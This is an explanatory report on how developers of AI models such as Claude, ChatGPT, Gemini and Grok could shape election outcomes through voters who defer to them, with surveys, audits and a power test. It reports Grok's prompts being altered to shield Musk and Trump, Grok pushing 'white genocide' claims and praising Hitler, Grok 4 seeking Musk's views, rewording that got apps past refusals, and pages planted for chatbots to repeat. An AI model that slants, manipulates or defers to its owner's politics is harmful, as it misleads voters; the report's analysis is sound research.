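# Developer influence over electorates that defer to AI advice

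## What does it mean for voters to defer to AI, and how could that give developers power?

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In the American elections of 2026, some voters used them to work through a ballot. Each assistant has a developer, the company that trains the model and sets its default behavior. If many voters adopt what an assistant tells them, its unelected developer's choices about training, wording and refusals could affect who wins.

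Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles County, photographed her primary ballot and asked Claude, the assistant made by the company Anthropic, whom to vote for. Claude declined. She rephrased, asking for links to well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic voting, and Claude then linked to voter guides and went through the races. For mayor she wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, and was torn. Claude's advice was to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, and not for Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. The account comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from July, which leaves open how Taylor then marked her ballot. (Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both went through.)

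Taylor chose the aim, and Claude judged that Bass served it better than Raman. A developer's potential power depends on how many votes rest on such judgements and how much the developer controls them.

### From looking up a fact to handing over the vote

Voters rely on AI assistants to very different degrees. A rough scale has five steps: looking up a fact, comparing candidates, getting matched with a candidate, following a recommendation, and delegating the vote to the assistant.

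Looking up a fact means asking questions such as when the primary is or where to register. Americans once took these questions to a librarian or an election office, as States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) observes. A wrong answer can keep someone from voting, even if the question seems to have little to do with politics. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that puts voters' questions to chatbots, found in October 2026 that 5.9% of answers about voting logistics had errors that could mislead a voter, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). In one test, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that part of the study ran through the API, the programmers' access to the model, where some safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit said its own comparison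 of the API with the website gave similar results.

A voter who uses an assistant to compare candidates gets more help from it but still makes the choice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Lisa Veldran, a retired city council staffer in Wisconsin, had Gemini make a table comparing two candidates for governor. Rikki Powers in Baltimore photographed his ballot, asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate and checked some of the links. He told the Times that this ballot took him an hour, while his previous one had taken about 20 hours of research.

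In matching, the voter states their values and the assistant names the candidate who fits them. Chris Johnson, a libertarian in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Republican primary for governor was the most libertarian, and it named Brad Raffensperger. Voting advice applications such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat have done this for years with a fixed questionnaire and a published method, whereas an assistant does it in conversation, using a rule that no outsider can look up.

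This can easily lead to a recommendation. Claude at first refused to tell NPR's reporters whom to vote for, but when they said they were in a hurry and wanted the most left-leaning candidates, it named one per race. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, had Claude suggest those closest to his values and then asked it how to choose strategically between the last two. He finished the ballot in under half an hour and called it "the most informed voting that I have ever done".

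Software that casts people's votes or stands in for them as voters exists only in simulations and proposals. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) describes more than 50,000 AI personas that estimated how abstainers would have voted, across 363 scenarios of participatory budgeting and national elections. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) imagines bots replacing elected representatives, and its most pressing concern is that someone central would have to build the system and then give up power over it.

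### Deference and relay

People defer to an adviser when they adopt its answer because the adviser gave it, without weighing the reasons themselves. They can do this anywhere on the scale, even on deadlines. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) applies a strict philosophical version of deference, the "pre-emption thesis", to chatbot users. In this version, the authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence rather than counting as one more piece of evidence.

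The main argument for deferring so completely is that if an adviser is reliably right more often than the user, mixing in the user's own hunches risks making its answer worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out this argument but rejects it for AI systems because they are opaque and give few signs when they go wrong. He argues that users should treat the output as one weighty reason among others, and hold back from deferring when the question is outside the field where the system has proved reliable, when the system shows systematic bias, when a comparably reliable adviser disagrees, or when they know something it probably missed.

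The track-record argument works poorly for voting. A system that reads X-rays can build up a record because later tests show whether the tumour was there. Nobody can keep such a record for "vote for Bass", because whether that was good advice depends partly on what Taylor wanted. Parts of her question did have checkable answers, such as what Bass had done in office, and deferring on those is much easier to defend. Some voters already run checks of the kind Lange recommends. Tyler Black in Nashville compares one chatbot's answers with another's, although Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that he had seen no evidence that this works.

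A relay is a voter or electorate whose vote passes on the adviser's output and would change if that output changed. Anyone who defers on the choice of candidate is a relay, but a voter can also be a relay without deferring. Powers made up his own mind using bullet points that Claude had picked, and a different selection might have led him to a different candidate. A survey that counts only people who say they did what the chatbot told them will therefore miss some of the influence.

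### How an assistant arrives at an answer

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. What it can write about a candidate depends on what people have written about her and what the developer put into the collection. After this first training, the model has no settled politics. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed studies of models from 2024 and earlier and found that they reflected a wide spectrum of opinion at this stage.

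Post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives. The developer rewards some answers over others, often based on people's ratings, and the model learns a style, something like a set of values, and a tendency to refuse certain requests. In the studies that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed, post-trained models tended to pick libertarian and progressive options in multiple-choice tests, but their answers were much more balanced when users asked questions freely.

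An assistant's answers also depend on two things added to the trained model, the system prompt and retrieval. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. In retrieval, the assistant searches web pages or databases for information on which to base its answer. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, note that because training data end at some date, an assistant is unlikely to know what parties promised during the campaign unless it searches.

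According to the Times, the refusal in Taylor's exchange came from training. The links to voter guides presumably came from retrieval. The source of the preference for Bass is unknown. It could have been one of the guides, old news coverage, or how the model weighed them. NPR, citing Batista, reported that AI companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or choose sources. An outsider can therefore rarely tell which layer produced a given answer.

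### A test for power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who sends drivers down a side street has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would do it anyway. Dahl measured the amount of power as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability of the response if A acts and p₂ is the probability if A does not. If a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays, and a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's M is 0.98.

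*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) applies a similar idea to companies that run algorithms. It measures the effect of a change to a firm's system as the difference between what happens to each person with and without the change, averaged over the population. The firm's performative power is the largest average effect it could produce through any change available to it.

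For an election, the test has two parts. The developer has power over the result if changing its settings would change the result while the voters' values and the facts of the race stayed the same. Settings here are everything in training, instructions and retrieval that the developer controls. The voters have power over the result if a change in their values would change it while the settings stayed the same.

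Suppose a town of 100 voters is choosing between two candidates for mayor: Adams, who is better on buses, and Brown, who is better on taxes. Seventy voters never consult an AI assistant, and they split 36 to 34 for Adams. The other thirty tell the same assistant their priorities and follow its answer. Twelve care mostly about buses, eight care mostly about taxes, and ten care equally about both. For those ten, the assistant needs a default, which is what it does when the user hasn't given an instruction on the point. It might stress experience in office, which favours Adams, or restraint in spending, which favours Brown. The assistant could give either answer without saying anything false. Adams leads 48 to 42 before those ten votes are counted, so the default decides who wins.

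| Default for the ten | Voters' values | Adams | Brown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | As they are | 58 | 42 |
| Restraint in spending | As they are | 48 | 52 |
| Restraint in spending | Five of the tax voters come to care more about buses | 53 | 47 |

The developer can change who wins by changing the default, though voters can reverse this by changing their minds. Developers can therefore have power over the result even when assistants respond to what voters want, and voters can still have power when developers do. Voters would lose all of their power only if everyone followed an assistant whose answer ignored their values.

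Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that modest effects on individuals can add up to considerable power when one party controls all of them. An AI system's default may change only ten votes in a hundred, all from people who were already wavering. But it pushes everyone it reaches in the same direction, while the effects of a thousand campaign volunteers who each sway a neighbour partly cancel out.

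The test depends on which changes are allowed. Any developer could in principle order its assistant to name Brown whatever the user says, which in the example would give Brown 64 votes, at least until the users noticed and left. A useful estimate should include only changes that a developer could make without driving its users away. The test also counts improvements, so a developer exercises power if it corrects a wrong registration deadline and thereby lets enough people vote to change the result, whether or not that power is objectionable.

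### Steering, slant and unused power

Deliberate steering, the case people fear most, occurs when a developer chooses a setting in order to help one side. A deliberate political choice without that aim doesn't count. Atkinson and Saproza recount that before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, which was a deliberate choice with no evident aim of helping anyone. Showing that a developer steered voters therefore requires evidence of its aim, such as internal messages or the instructions themselves.

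Slant is a tilt towards one party or side, measured against a stated baseline, and it can arise without anyone wanting it. Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on three issues (taxes and spending, immigration, and climate), along with how much each voter cared about each issue, and had it recommend a party. Their baseline was a formula that multiplies the distance between voter and party on each issue by the issue's importance to the voter, adds these up, and picks the party with the smallest total. Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70% of the voters. But Gemini recommended the AfD, a far-right party, about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Three issues are a limited basis for choosing a party, and a different formula would have given a somewhat different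 gap, but it is hard to imagine that Google wanted this slant.

An unintended slant may even run against the owner's politics. PJ Media (2025), a conservative site, reported in November that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company, had recommended a straight Democratic ticket on a sample Virginia ballot. The report relied on a handful of screenshots and the writer's own test on part of a California ballot, so it is weak evidence of how often this happened. Dahl's measure of power does not depend on the intentions of whoever holds it, and he allowed for negative power, as when a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably lead his son to go swimming instead.

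Framing, which is the choice of issues, facts, order and wording, can also slant advice. A reporter for Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) found that Claude summarized a California campaign-finance measure as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was about the influence of big money. Either summary could sway a voter who reads nothing else.

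A developer may be able to change an election result but leave its AI's settings alone. Philosophers disagree about cases like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination treats it as an open question whether merely having power of a certain structure is enough to dominate, or whether someone has to exercise it. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, considers Brian Barry's objection that getting the outcome one wanted without intervening is no evidence of power. The counterfactual test is consistent with Barry's point because it depends on whether the result would have been different under other settings, not on whether the developer's favourite won. A company can therefore meet the test without ever having tried to change a result. *Performative Prediction* (2023) likewise allows performative power to describe what a platform is able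 to do as well as what it did.

### Campaigns and outsiders

Campaigns, like developers, can reach voters through their own chatbots. Wisconsin Public Radio described a virtual assistant that the group Defend Our Courts used in a Wisconsin race. Its software drew solely on the group's own material, so the group decided what the assistant would tell people. A campaign can also instruct a general-purpose model to argue for its candidate. The developer decides whether to permit this, but the persuasion follows the campaign's instructions. An experiment in which a model is instructed to persuade is therefore poor evidence of how the developer's defaults affect voters who just ask a question.

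Outsiders such as campaigns and influence operations also now write web pages for chatbots to find and repeat, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it". These pages may change votes even when the developer's settings stay the same, so outsiders have power of their own. But a planted page works only if the assistant retrieves it, and the developer decides which sources the assistant searches and how far it relies on them.

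## How many voters ask AI assistants about elections, and how many follow the answer?

Developers can affect an election through their AI assistants only if enough voters consult the assistants. In surveys, between 8% and 40% of people say they use AI chatbots for election information or plan to. Pollsters know much less about how many people follow the answers.

### The main surveys

The lowest and best documented of these figures comes from Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 American adults between 12 and 18 October, about two weeks before the midterms. Eight percent said they were using AI chatbots "to find out information related to the 2026 elections". Of these, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. Forty percent of them, or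 about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions for how to decide their vote.

Pew selects its panel at random, which is better than advertising for volunteers, but the 3% estimate is still rough. FingerLakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that only 427 respondents used chatbots for this purpose, so results for that group have a margin of error of 5.7 points. The cumulative response rate, which accounts for people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out, was 3%.

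The highest figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship, which worked with Carter Center researchers and found that 40% of Americans had used AI for at least one election task, up from 28% two weeks earlier. The share who had used a chatbot to learn about candidates for Congress or governor rose from 14% to 25%. These numbers deserve less weight than Pew's because Lebanon24, the news site that reported them, gives no sample size, dates or question wording.

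In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot and 58% were very unlikely to. In March, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults why they used chatbots to learn about politics. About 56% said they never did, which leaves about 44% who did at least sometimes.

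In Britain, AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes a government survey of 2,499 adults around the general election of 2024. Thirty-two percent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had looked for information directly relevant to their electoral choice. (In a separate experiment, people learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines.)

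*Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) cites other European figures, specifically on voting advice, without giving sample sizes or question wording. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use chatbot voting advice in the parliamentary election of October 2025. Before the British local elections of May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote, and nearly 5% had already done so.

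| Source | Date | People surveyed | Use of chatbots | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | October 2026 | 5,273 US adults | Using them for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Lebanon24 | 2026 | Americans, number not given | Had used them for at least one election task | 40% |
| Change Research | May 2026 | 1,892 US registered voters | Likely to use them to learn about candidates | 15% |
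| Verasight | March 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Use them to get informed about politics | 44% |
| AI Security Institute | Around the 2024 election | 2,499 UK adults | Had sought information relevant to their vote | 13% |
| Erikson | Before October 2025 | Dutch citizens | Planned to use them for voting advice | 10% |
| Erikson | Before May 2026 | UK voters | Had used them to decide how to vote | Nearly 5% |

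### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation in these estimates arises because the surveys asked about different tasks. Someone who asks ChatGPT to explain a tariff is using it for politics, and so counts toward Verasight's 44%, but would probably not tell Pew that they were looking for election information. This difference may also explain why Pew found that 15% of American chatbot users were using chatbots for the election in 2026, half the British share two years earlier, although chatbots had become far more common. The British figure covers uses "relevant to their electoral choice", which could include questions about immigration or taxes.

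Timing also affects these figures. Pew asked what people were doing in mid-October, so it missed anyone who first used a chatbot while filling out their ballot. Change Research and the Dutch pollsters asked about plans, which people may not carry out. Stated plans have changed little in the United States since 2023, when 14% of adults in a poll described in UChicago News' *Poll finds bipartisan concern about use of artificial intelligence in 2024 elections* were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the presidential election. Only 30% had ever used a chatbot or image generator then, whereas about half of adults now use chatbots.

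Neither explanation easily accounts for the 40%. If about half of adults use chatbots at all, four in five of those users must have used them for an election task. Pew's results also imply that only about 6% of adults were looking up candidates' positions, while 25% in the other survey had used a chatbot to learn about candidates. A list of specific tasks may have helped people remember their use, or the sample may have had too many heavy users. Some of the difference could also be real, if the fieldwork was closer to Election Day. Without the questionnaire and the dates, it is hard to choose between these possibilities, and Pew's 8% is the safer figure for mid-October.

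People may also disagree about what counts as using AI. Google puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results, and a voter who reads one may not think of it as asking a chatbot. In the Change Research poll, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and online manipulation, reports that nearly 10% of Americans get news from chatbots, while 60% say they read AI summaries in search results, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026).

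A count of chatbot users leaves out people who read AI summaries about a race in Google's search results without having chosen to consult an AI. Google controls these summaries much as it controls Gemini's answers. Nobody seems to know how many searches about candidates produce one.

### Counting conversations instead of people

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations with Claude, which date from 21 to 27 September according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer 'Where do I vote?' and deliver election results* (2026). About 5.75% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of conversations, or about 25 in a sample of that size.

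Pew found that 40% of people who used chatbots for the election wanted suggestions for their vote, but in Anthropic's sample, users asked for a choice in only about 2% of election conversations. Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations, so a voter who talks to Claude a hundred times in the autumn and asks about the ballot once would be an election user in Pew's survey, while 99 of their conversations would count as something else. Pew's wording is also broader, since "suggestions for how to make their vote choices" could include advice on which issues to compare. In a Yale study reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, 36% of about 2,500 weekly chatbot users asked for help choosing a candidate, which is closer to Pew's result, though they were taking part in an experiment about the election.

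Use of AI assistants for election questions rose sharply as the vote approached. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Some of these users presumably wanted the results, which Anthropic had planned to show in Claude on election night. Still, many voters probably asked their first election question after Pew finished its October survey.

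In *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation of any kind, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that most people wanted information and did not ask Claude to choose for them. But Anthropic says it wants users to reach their own conclusions, so it has an interest in finding that they do, and outsiders cannot easily check how it sorted the conversations. Someone who asks Claude for a table of two candidates' records and then votes based on it would also count as seeking information. No comparable count for ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok appears to be public.

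### Who asks, and about which races

Younger people are more likely to ask chatbots about elections. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and older. Change Research found that 21% of voters under 35 were likely to do so, compared with 8% of those over 65. The age gap seems to be new, because younger adults in the 2023 poll were no more likely than older ones to say they would use chatbots for this.

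Change Research also found that 21% of voters of colour were likely to use a chatbot, compared with 12% of white voters. Differences by party were small.

Undecided voters were less likely than decided ones to consult a chatbot, even though they have the most need of advice. Among voters who had not chosen a party for Congress, 9% were likely to consult one, compared with 15% of those voting Democratic and 17% of those voting Republican. The undecided were also less likely to use every other source in the poll, from news articles to friends. They seem to pay less attention to politics in general, and a free assistant doesn't change that by itself. However, the poll took place six months before the election, and nobody seems to have published a figure for people who made up their minds in the last week.

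Voters who have firmly decided on one race may know nothing about another. A loyal Democrat knows how to vote for the Senate but may never have heard of anyone running for county judge. People seem to rely on assistants most in these less familiar contests. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or to decide for them in judicial races and ballot measures, but it did not say how much more likely.

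Interviews with voters fit this pattern. In NPR's *Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates* (2026), Tyler Black of Nashville, who checks one chatbot against another, said he used them for local candidates but not for House or Senate candidates. Other voters said the decline of local news had left them with few alternatives. Tyler Koch, a Californian, told Marketplace he would consider a chatbot for "the more obscure elections where I don't have go-to resources already".

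Reporters sought out these few people, so we can't tell from them how common the habit is. If it is common, a national figure such as 8% could hide much heavier reliance in down-ballot races, where voters know least and, in nonpartisan contests, can't fall back on a party label. Erikson points out that local candidates get less media coverage and may publish less detailed platforms, so assistants often have less information about these races too.

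### Trust and checking

Most people say they distrust what AI tells them about politics. The Associated Press article *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* reports a 2024 AP-NORC poll in which about two-thirds of adults had little or no confidence that chatbots and AI search results were reliable and factual. In the National Conference on Citizenship's survey, only about 22% had much confidence that AI could give neutral information on candidates. When Change Research asked voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves gave more accurate information about candidates, 14% chose AI, 36% chose the candidates, and another 36% thought neither was accurate.

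People are warier still of letting an assistant help with the choice itself. Verasight asked how comfortable they would be "using an AI chatbot to help you decide which candidate to vote for". Thirty-eight percent were not at all comfortable and 25% were not very comfortable. The other 37% were at least somewhat comfortable, and among people aged 30 to 49 the figure was 48%. In the 2023 poll, fewer than one in ten adults thought it would be a good thing for voters to choose candidates this way. The contrast suggests that attitudes may have softened, but the two questions differ too much to prove it.

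General distrust of chatbots may not protect the voters who do consult them. The groups most likely to use chatbots also trust them more. Among voters under 35, 31% thought AI information was at least as accurate as the candidates' own. Users can also be sceptical and still rely on the answers. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, told NPR that ChatGPT was "kind of a people pleaser", but he spent hours going through his ballot with it and felt almost ready to vote. Rafael Batista, the Johns Hopkins researcher, warned in the same report that knowing a model is agreeable and persuasive is not enough to guard against its influence.

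No pollster appears to have asked how often people check an assistant's answers about an election. Emily McHenry in New Jersey told Marketplace that a chatbot would be her first source but that she would look at others. Pew's survey suggests that many people consult a chatbot after other sources, since 71% of those who used one for election information did so to check something they had heard or read elsewhere. The chatbot may well be the last source these people consult, in which case no later check would catch its mistakes.

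### The question nobody has asked

None of these surveys measures deference. The closest is the British finding that nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote, but that could include people who read a summary and made up their own minds. The 3% in Pew's survey wanted suggestions, but the chatbot may have refused some of them, others may have ignored the advice, and some probably got the name of the candidate they already preferred.

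Surveys since the election have not filled the gap. *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 1% of Americans named AI chatbots as their main source for the results and 14% named search engines. People follow results after they have voted, so these figures don't measure whether they used AI to decide how to vote.

A survey that measured deference would have to go race by race, because someone may defer on the county judge and on nothing else. It could ask each voter who had consulted an assistant:

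1. Before you asked, which candidate were you leaning towards, if any?
2. Which candidate did the assistant recommend or make look better?
3. Whom did you vote for?
4. Apart from the assistant's answer, what reasons did you have for that choice?

A voter has very probably deferred to the assistant if they had no leaning, voted for the candidate it favoured and can give no reason of their own. If they already leaned towards that candidate, the matching vote shows only agreement. Agreement is likely to be common, because an assistant that picks up a user's politics may favour the candidate they would have chosen anyway. The share of voters who "followed the advice" would therefore overstate the share whose votes the advice changed.

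People who have just voted for a candidate tend to feel that they always preferred that candidate, so they may not remember their earlier preference accurately. Pollsters would do better to ask voters whom they prefer before those voters open the assistant, and to collect the conversation, with permission, instead of relying on their account of it.

Even this would miss relays who weigh the reasons themselves, because they can't reliably report what they would have done if the AI had given a different answer. To find them, researchers have to give similar voters different answers and compare their choices.

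## How can a developer shape what an assistant says about politics?

A developer can change what voters read at every stage of producing an answer, from choosing the training texts to placing an advertisement beside the reply. These changes can take anywhere from minutes to months. The quickest can reach every user of a product at once, and outsiders tend to notice them only when the answers become strange.

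### Training

The developer first decides which texts the model learns from, how much weight each kind gets and what to filter out. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Elon Musk's company xAI trains its model Grok partly on posts from X, the social network he also owns. A model trained on more posts from X will presumably pick up more of the opinions in them. Developers disclose little about these decisions, and no public case seems to isolate the effect of any one decision on a model's political answers.

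The nearest evidence is a test of two assistants with and without internet access. Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, gave GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 a prompt that demanded one candidate's name and forbade hedging. GPT mostly named Democrats and Grok mostly named Republicans. Parikh then tested 30 races without internet access, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, while Grok made no choice in 27 and chose the Democrat in three. So GPT's lean seems to come from the trained model, and Grok's mostly from what it searches for and finds. But 30 races is a small sample, and the test can't separate the effects of training data from those of post-training.

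Developers write the rules for which answers earn a reward in post-training. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes the main companies' rules for elections. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude not to volunteer political opinions. Someone still has to decide whether "the tax cut mostly helped the rich" is an opinion or a fact, and the model learns from that decision too.

### The system prompt: Grok in 2025

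An employee can edit a few lines of the system prompt, and every answer from then on follows the new version. xAI did this repeatedly in 2025, and several of the changes became public.

In February, Grok was naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation on X. The Verge's *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’* reports that users then noticed an instruction to ignore sources "that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users could read the instruction because xAI did not hide the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, the head of engineering, blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture", according to The Decoder (2025), and said the review process had missed the change.

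xAI removed the line, but by April Grok had stopped making the accusation anyway, although the company said the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suspects retraining or some other hidden adjustment. When someone called for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies to X users whatever they had asked. One user had shown it a picture of a dog, and another wanted a baseball player's statistics. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the pattern, and other outlets confirmed it within about a day. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok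 "to provide a specific response on a political topic". The exact wording is known only from Grok's replies describing an instruction to treat the genocide as real, and a chatbot's account of its instructions can be wrong.

The company restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

In its next change to Grok's published prompts, over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek reports. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

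xAI apologised, but gave a different cause. It said an update had brought back old instructions by mistake and that these were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Its engineers had run experiments on the prompt to find which lines were responsible. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces the three they blamed. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending the politically correct, another to match the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human". The first of these lines did not appear anywhere in the prompts xAI had published, as Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out. Outsiders who relied on the public record would have been reading the wrong instructions.

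The New York Times tested how xAI's prompts affected Grok's politics by asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, under prompts used at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it wrote that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and he promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered that data linked the left to more violent incidents.

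By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). xAI could use the prompt to change Grok's politics very quickly, but not precisely.

Grok 4, which xAI launched that same week, looked for the views of its owner, Elon Musk, apparently without being told to. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that when a user asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok read the polls, searched Musk's posts for his view and found none, then said that Zohran Mamdani's proposals "could conflict with Elon's vision". xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for its company's. To fix this, xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent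 analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The company has since made Grok's politics a selling point. In early 2026, a spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Grok's instructions are still hard to inspect. In the Convovo test of October 2026, every API request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or fragments of text, that the researchers could not see or remove.

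### Search and sources

An assistant that searches the web chooses its own search terms. In the Convovo test, GPT searched more often for healthcare and abortion, and Grok for immigration, taxes, crime and energy. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that GPT also sometimes looked up the Democrat but not the Republican.

Their sources also differed. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, and posts on X appeared in 41%. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content partnerships with the last three. A licensing deal can make a publisher's text easier for an assistant to use, but the Associated Press would rank high in almost any search for election news, so the citations alone don't show that the deals affected which sources GPT used.

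A developer can also drop a source overnight. ChatGPT stopped citing Democracy Works, its official source of voting information, in answers to requests for voting advice after the midterms, according to CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). (CITP is Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.)

### Refusals

Prem and Kshirsagar find four ways an assistant can handle an election question: answering from a trusted source, giving neutral information, sending the user elsewhere, and refusing. The developer decides which questions get which treatment. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer when Convovo asked whom to vote for, but the same companies' models answered through the API. Parikh said that simple rewording got the apps to answer too.

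An assistant can favour one side by refusing some political questions and answering others. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, asked 12 models which presidential candidate best fitted various adjectives. The models avoided choosing more than 40% of the time for every adjective, but they avoided "weak" and "incompetent" more often than "divisive". When they did choose, they mostly applied "divisive" to Trump. Uneven refusals like these influence which faults voters hear about, even if the developer never intended that.

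### Memory and follow-up questions

Personalisation means adapting answers to what the assistant remembers or infers about the user. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, just before the midterms. The audit put the same questions to ChatGPT through each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, which were not told which answers were personalised, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

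With memory on, answers shifted slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The shift came from what the answers emphasised, since sources and tone hardly differed. In a repeat a week after the election, the shift was 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

This kind of slant pushes Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so much of its effect should cancel out in the vote count, unlike the effect of a default that pushes everyone the same way.

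An assistant can also ask about the user's views before it gives advice. Erikson found that chatbots often do this, although in her testing they suggested candidates to watch after she had told them very little. In the town with Adams and Brown, an assistant that first asks "How do you get to work?" will find more voters who care about buses than one that first asks about the property tax bill. Both questions are reasonable, and the voter supplies every answer. No one appears to have audited assistants' follow-up questions, which would require examining whole conversations instead of single replies.

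### Emphasis, length and advertising

Answers can contain much the same facts and still read differently. Cen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the healthcare debate before 2024. When the prompt began "I am a Democrat", the answer opened by saying that Democrats wanted wider access and affordability. When it began "I am a Republican", the answer put Republican priorities first, including lower costs and more consumer choice. A developer could shift the emphasis in the same ways for every user by changing the model's style instructions. It could also cut the usual answer from 300 words to 100, so that the model would have to select which of a candidate's policies to leave out.

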